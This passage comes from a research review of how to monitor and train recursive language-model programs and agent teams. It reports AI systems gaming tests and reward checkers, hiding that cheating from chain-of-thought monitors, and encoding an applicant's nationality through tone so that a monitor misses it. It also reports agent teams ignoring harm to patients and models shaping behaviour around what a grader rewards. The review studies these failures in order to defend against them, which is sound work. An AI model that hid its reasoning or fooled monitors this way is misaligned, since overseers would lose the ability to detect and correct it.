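| The whole conversation so far, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
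| Passages that a first model quotes from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

Monitors that saw the whole conversation missed about 5% of the split tasks, compared with more than 20% for monitors that saw only the latest message. A monitor that judged the overall intent of the tasks did very well on split tasks but no better than chance on injected instructions. Judging the agent's actions worked for both.

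Monitors had much more trouble locating the harm in split tasks. Those that judged the agent's actions placed their first flag inside the harmful stretch on 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts. Most of the other first flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Counting flags up to four messages early as correct raised the scores by 14 to 27 percentage points.

If the monitor can stop a live program, an early flag interrupts work that may still be harmless. If the monitor reads a finished trace, an early flag still identifies the right run, but a human reviewer who looks only at the flagged node may find nothing wrong and dismiss the alarm.

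The researchers also made versions of the transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. In a call tree, a sub-call that properly refuses a harmful subquestion might therefore trigger an alarm. That alarm could be useful if the root model wrote the subquestion, but it would point to the sub-call instead of the root.

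The reported location scores are somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the best threshold using the same transcripts they scored, and choosing it on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's score on split tasks by about 12 points on average. A single model also wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools. The agent in these transcripts received every request in one conversation, whereas each helper in a call tree would receive only one piece of the task. A monitor that read each node alone would probably find split tasks harder than the monitor in the top row of the table did.

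### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the transcripts discussed so far, one agent was responsible for the misbehaviour. When many copies of a model work together, misbehaviour by one copy might also affect the others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They were instructed not to write code aimed at passing particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

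When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

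In Vaid's tests, a reviewer model read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied the approach. A monitor that correctly flags a node may therefore help little if later nodes can still read that node's output. Removing the rejected work might help, but Vaid did not test that.

The spread of cheating depended on agents seeing one another's work, and sub-calls in a recursive program usually don't. Cheating could still spread if the code pastes one reply into later subquestions or if calls share files, but two sub-calls that label different batches of questions have no such connection.

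The root model is more exposed to the influence of earlier cheats because it keeps its history across turns. When Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem then cheated 70% of the time on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%. This is some evidence that starting a new call can reduce the effect of earlier cheating, which would favour designs that hand the rest of a task to a fresh recursive call. However, all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the models' weights did not change during the experiments.

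### Harm that no node takes responsibility for

A tree can also produce a harmful result without any node cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model. In each software team, a manager split the task among eight coders who could not message one another, much as a root model divides work among sub-calls.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases and keeping the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than single agents. With two less capable models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was 5 points or less. On a second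 task, recommending news articles while limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the gap doesn't simply grow with capability.

To find out why the sepsis teams did worse, the researchers had a model read every agent's transcript and note whether anyone tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all of these less often, and those who noticed harm were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting for these behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. They explained much less of the gap on the news task.

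Reviewing each coder's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change any file.

Unlike these coders, who shared a folder and could run the complete program, an ordinary sub-call that receives only a piece of text has no chance to notice the harm. The root model therefore has to test the combined result or launch a node that can. All the models in the study were from Anthropic, and the researchers did not train any of them to work in teams.

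The result also matters for where developers put monitors. Each coder can complete its assigned module correctly while the finished program sends patients with sepsis home untreated. A monitor that reads each node separately would have nothing to flag, because the failure is that no node checked the whole program.

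## Training methods meant to keep traces honest

A developer who can judge whether traces are honest could use those judgements in training, rewarding the model for honest traces as well as correct answers. The model could instead learn to write traces that satisfy the judge without being honest. Most experiments with these methods use a single model that writes out its reasoning, and a few use short, fixed sequences of calls.

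### Judging steps as well as results

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an early experiment with a tree of model calls, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into passages, the model summarised the passages, and further calls summarised the summaries until only one was left. People chose the better of two summaries at a single node. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. Each node was a separate attempt, and no reward passed between nodes.

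The people judging a node did not have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same feedback without a tree would cost over 50 times as much per judgement. A reader could also trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the original passage. But the summaries often left out important details, and they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. The model never chose how to split the task, so the experiment provides little evidence about training a root model to write good subquestions.

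*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on a single model's solutions to grade-school maths problems. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a correct final answer contained a step that people judged faulty. In each case the model wrote 96 solutions and the researchers used a rule to pick one.

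| Training | Rule for picking a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
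| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on step scores | Reward model trained on human labels for steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a reward model's scores | Reward model trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |

The first two rows have similar rates of wrong answers, but outcome training produced many more correct answers with faulty reasoning. The last row complicates the case for judging steps, because a reward model trained only on final answers did about as well as one trained on human labels for each step. Uesato and colleagues found that the first model's scores agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They caution that this may be specific to their dataset. The answers to these problems are whole numbers, so faulty reasoning will rarely reach the right one by luck. An OOLONG comparison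 has three possible answers, so lucky correct answers would be much more common. The rates of faulty steps are also noisy, because people often disagreed about which steps were faulty. The 12.4% would be 2.1% if two people had to agree on a fault, and 22.8% if one person were enough.

Researchers have since extended step rewards to agents that use tools, as in the node rewards of Gandhi and colleagues. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes AgentPRM, which scores each action for its promise and progress, and SWE-TRACE, which scores steps in software work against a rubric. ARBOR, described in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), adds rubric scores for search agents when outcomes give no learning signal, for instance when every rollout of a question fails. FaithRL, in the same survey, rewards faithful intermediate steps to reduce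 made-up ones.

These rewards can measure whether a step is valid or whether it tends to lead to success. A common way to estimate the second is to continue the run many times from that step and count the successes. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes this method as unreliable, and as infeasible for complex long tasks. The method also would not make traces more honest where cheating works, since opening the answer key reliably leads to a correct answer.

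The usual objections to step rewards are that they require more resources and that a model can learn to exploit whatever scores the steps, as *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Developers can limit this exploitation by combining step scores with a check on the result, so that steps that look good are not enough to earn a high reward. They can also test the step scorer before using it, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides human labels for the steps of tool-using agents for this purpose.

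### Penalising traces that a monitor flags

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reduced a model's reward when a monitor objected to its chain of thought. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, this improved task performance and suppressed unwanted behaviour to some degree, but it could also lead the model to misbehave without showing it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* calls the result obfuscated reasoning, which contains bad behaviour that the monitor can't detect.

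For example, suppose a cheating run earns a reward of 1 but loses 1 if the monitor flags it, and an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds 10% of the time. Open cheating then earns nothing, and honest work earns 0.1 on average. A model that keeps cheating but stops mentioning it avoids the penalty and still earns 1.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave the model difficult maths problems and a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. A monitor read the model's reasoning for signs of cheating. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then exploit the checker.

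Developers may not notice when this happens. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) reports training runs that differed only in their random seed. A monitor's reading fell close to zero both in runs where the model rarely cheated and in runs where it almost always cheated. A drop in flags during training is therefore weak evidence that the penalty works.

Whether the pressure does harm seems to depend on how the reward for the reasoning relates to the reward for the result, which research from 2026 classifies as aligned, unrelated or in conflict. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites Kaufmann and colleagues for the finding that conflict can obscure the reasoning. By this account, rewarding a root model for noting which document a fact came from should be fairly safe, because the note doesn't interfere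 with a correct answer, but penalising it for mentioning a shortcut that earns full reward would be dangerous.

Leading developers have also applied such pressure by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several other released models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, and it still aims to avoid grading reasoning. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with that analysis but describes damage that the tests could have missed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. If the model had mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of those and lost reward each time, training might have taught it to stop mentioning such goals and changed nothing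 else, leaving the general monitorability score the same. This would have affected only about one attempt in 67,000, but the review notes that leading companies train at such a large scale that even this could exceed the training in most published experiments.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that penalising only bad outputs, and leaving the reasoning alone, can still obscure the reasoning in two ways. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. If safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, the reward for the output also reinforces the reasoning. The researchers' post *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that their remedies improved monitorability without loss of performance in two of three settings. An earlier version of the finding appeared in lukemarks, jacob_drori and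 colleagues' *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (2025). Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to that version because its single task involved a cheat that needed little or no reasoning.

Yan and Hewitt found that a faulty reward for results can lead models to cheat without revealing it in their reasoning, even when no monitor is used in training. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The models reasoned mainly about staying within the limit, while their answers could be three times too long. Across three tasks and three models, a monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating runs.

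One remedy is to tell the model which behaviour is rewarded. Researchers collected runs that had earned different rewards, used a language model to infer what the reward seemed to encourage, and added that description to the training prompts. The models then tended to write down their real aim, for example that they needed to produce a buggy solution. Monitorability scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The method helps auditors more than users, because the models still learned to cheat.

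Anwar and colleagues reward the link between reasoning and output instead of the monitor's verdict. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), they sample several attempts at each question and give each attempt the reward

*r* = [log *p*(own) − log *p*(average)]/*n*,

where *p*(own) is the probability of the attempt's output after its own reasoning, *p*(average) is the average probability of that same output after the reasoning of each attempt in the group, and *n* is the length of the output. If a model reasons honestly and then gives a negative number, that number is about as unlikely after its own reasoning as after any other, so *r* is close to zero. If the reasoning says that any negative number will pass, the number becomes much more likely and *r* goes up. Since no monitor takes part, there is no particular monitor for the model to fool.

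They tested this on a model that had learned to pass visible programming tests by cheating and to hide the cheating. At first, 86.3% of its solutions were cheats, and a monitor caught 1.4% of them. After training with the new reward, 26.6% were cheats. The monitor still missed most of these, catching 37.4%, and raised false alarms on 3.9% of the other solutions. The method also limits how much the model can change the outputs that follow from a given piece of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code. Without that limit, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but raised false alarms on 20.1% of the other solutions. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues also proved that reasoning can carry information about an output without carrying any about the misbehaviour a monitor is meant to detect.

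### Rewarding text that a weaker reader can check

A model can write honest reasoning that nobody can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that when reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, a model's solutions to grade-school maths problems grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate.

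Their method trains a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. When helpful, it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. When sneaky, it earns reward for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, train a new verifier, and repeat.

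Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often, though still less often than those of a model trained on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a *legibility tax*. The method worked when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, with about a thousandth of its training compute. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and when the two were equal, the prover did well but its solutions were hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

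For auditing, the main objection is that a checkable solution may not show how the model found the answer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that a legible solution lets a reader verify the answer however the prover arrived at it. To avoid the loss of accuracy from training for legibility, they suggest letting the model reason in one text and prove its answer in another. A root model trained that way might copy the answer from a key and then write a flawless proof. The method also needs problems with known answers, and it trains a model to write errors that people find harder to spot.

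Later work by Anwar and colleagues suggests that making reasoning readable need not always reduce accuracy. They first trained gpt-oss-120b to reason more briefly, which made its reasoning less complete and less legible, and then applied their reward for informative reasoning. On hard science questions, this recovered 56% of the loss in completeness and legibility and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Performance on two other benchmarks held steady or improved. However, the original loss was small, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale, and on competition maths the method recovered only 24% of the loss.

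### Limiting how far ahead a reward looks

All the methods so far try to recognise bad reasoning or make it visible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for everything that follows, so a model can learn to do something odd early on because it pays off later. Under their method, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, a step earns only

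*r* = immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful the step will be. The model can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

One of their experiments resembles a small recursive program. A Gemini model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

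With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. In the researchers' example, the summary for a Welsh applicant mentions a low debt-to-income ratio, while the summary for an English applicant with exactly the same figures warns of very little disposable income. The monitor flagged almost nothing. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality made no difference.

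The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were correct but trivially easy. When trained with MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on tests the researchers had held back.

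The drawback of MONA is that the model can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. For today's systems, they recommend better monitoring instead of MONA. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that returns the expected test results. They say single-step cheating is often easier to detect, and advise developers to make each step the largest unit they can evaluate accurately.

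The approval must not depend on the outcome. In another test, the researchers ran a frozen copy of the model on each summary and used the quality of the copy's loan decision as the approval. The hidden signals came back because the frozen copy also reacted to the summary's tone.

### Why a judge becomes a target

Step scores, penalties and approval all come from a judge, and a model may learn to do whatever it believes the judge will reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from reinforcement learning without safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only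 by breaking a promise to be honest.

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's behaviour had therefore become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. This sensitivity also rose in similar tests on harmless coding-style choices. The results come from one training run and a limited set of tasks, and models given safety training may behave differently.

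Varied training data may not solve this. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards gets as much reward as one that shares its developers' goals, so training does not favor the second. The trace may not reveal the difference either. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader that it never mentioned.

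Judging every node of a call tree gives the model many more chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Suppose one text in 1,000 fools the judge, and training uses four runs per question. If the judge reads only the final answer of each run, it is fooled about once in 250 questions. If it reads 400 nodes in each run, it reads 1,600 texts per question, and one or two of them will probably fool it. Each time a text fools the judge, training makes that kind of text more common.

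Kirchner and colleagues tested how well verifiers resist provers trained purely to convince them, counting an attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute could still be fooled this way until the fourth round of retraining. Against verifiers ten times larger, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A strong verifier that developers keep retraining on new attempts to fool it is therefore a much better choice than a fixed one, though these attacks were limited and the problems had known answers.

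### A root model with frozen helpers

Apart from node rewards, nobody appears to have tried these methods when training a recursive language-model program with reinforcement learning. How the others would work there can therefore only be inferred from the experiments above.

When the helper models are frozen, only the root model's turns need judging, and RLM-27B took few enough turns per run for people to label a sample. Zhang and colleagues applied a simple check to each step when preparing examples of chained tasks for imitation training. The software allowed two attempts at a task and released the next one only after an answer passed. Of the 2,479 examples they kept, 2,277 had passed and 202 had stopped correctly after failing twice. Those 202, about 8%, showed the model how to admit failure, which rewarding correct answers does not do.

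A monitor's penalty would be safer if it applied to what the code does rather than how the trace reads, because the root model can avoid a penalty on suspicious wording by rewording the trace. An isolated environment can record that the program opened the answer key, regardless of its comments and variable names. A small verifier could also reward the root model for a trace that is easy to check, but only a separate test, such as replacing sub-answers, would show whether the answer came from that trace.

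The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues weakens the case for frozen helpers. A frozen helper can't learn a private code, but the root model can still discover which tone or emphasis already influences it. In the experiment, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning first learned a signal that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later a better one that did need coordination. Freezing the helper should block only the second kind. To discourage both, an overseer would have to approve each subquestion before the helper replies, and the root model would get no reward for that subquestion from the final answer.

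### A tree of jointly trained calls

When every node learns and all nodes share weights, a trick that fools the judge at one node quickly becomes available at the others. A judge with the same weights would be a poor safeguard, since Kirchner and colleagues got poor results from a verifier as large as the prover. The judge should probably be a separate model that developers retrain as the tree changes.

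Penalties for flagged text are riskiest in recursive programs, because the nodes that write and read subquestions can develop a private code together. Anwar and colleagues' limit on private codes might help if developers applied it to the helpers by penalising changes in how they answer a given subquestion, which would be a looser form of freezing them.

The reward for informative reasoning would be harder to transfer to recursive programs. It compares attempts at the same question. If every attempt gets the same correct sub-answers, those sub-answers don't make any one attempt's final answer more likely than another's, so the reward would be zero even for a program that relied on them completely.

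The book summaries of Wu and colleagues are the closest existing example of a myopic tree. Each node was rewarded only for its own summary, so no call could increase its reward by passing a hidden signal to the call above it. In Gandhi and colleagues' method without the delegation bonus, a sub-call is likewise rewarded only for its own subtask, but its parent is still rewarded for whatever the subquestion leads to. Full myopia would remove that reward too, but then a call that summarised chapter 3 would earn nothing extra for keeping a minor detail that mattered in chapter 30, unless the overseer had foreseen its importance.
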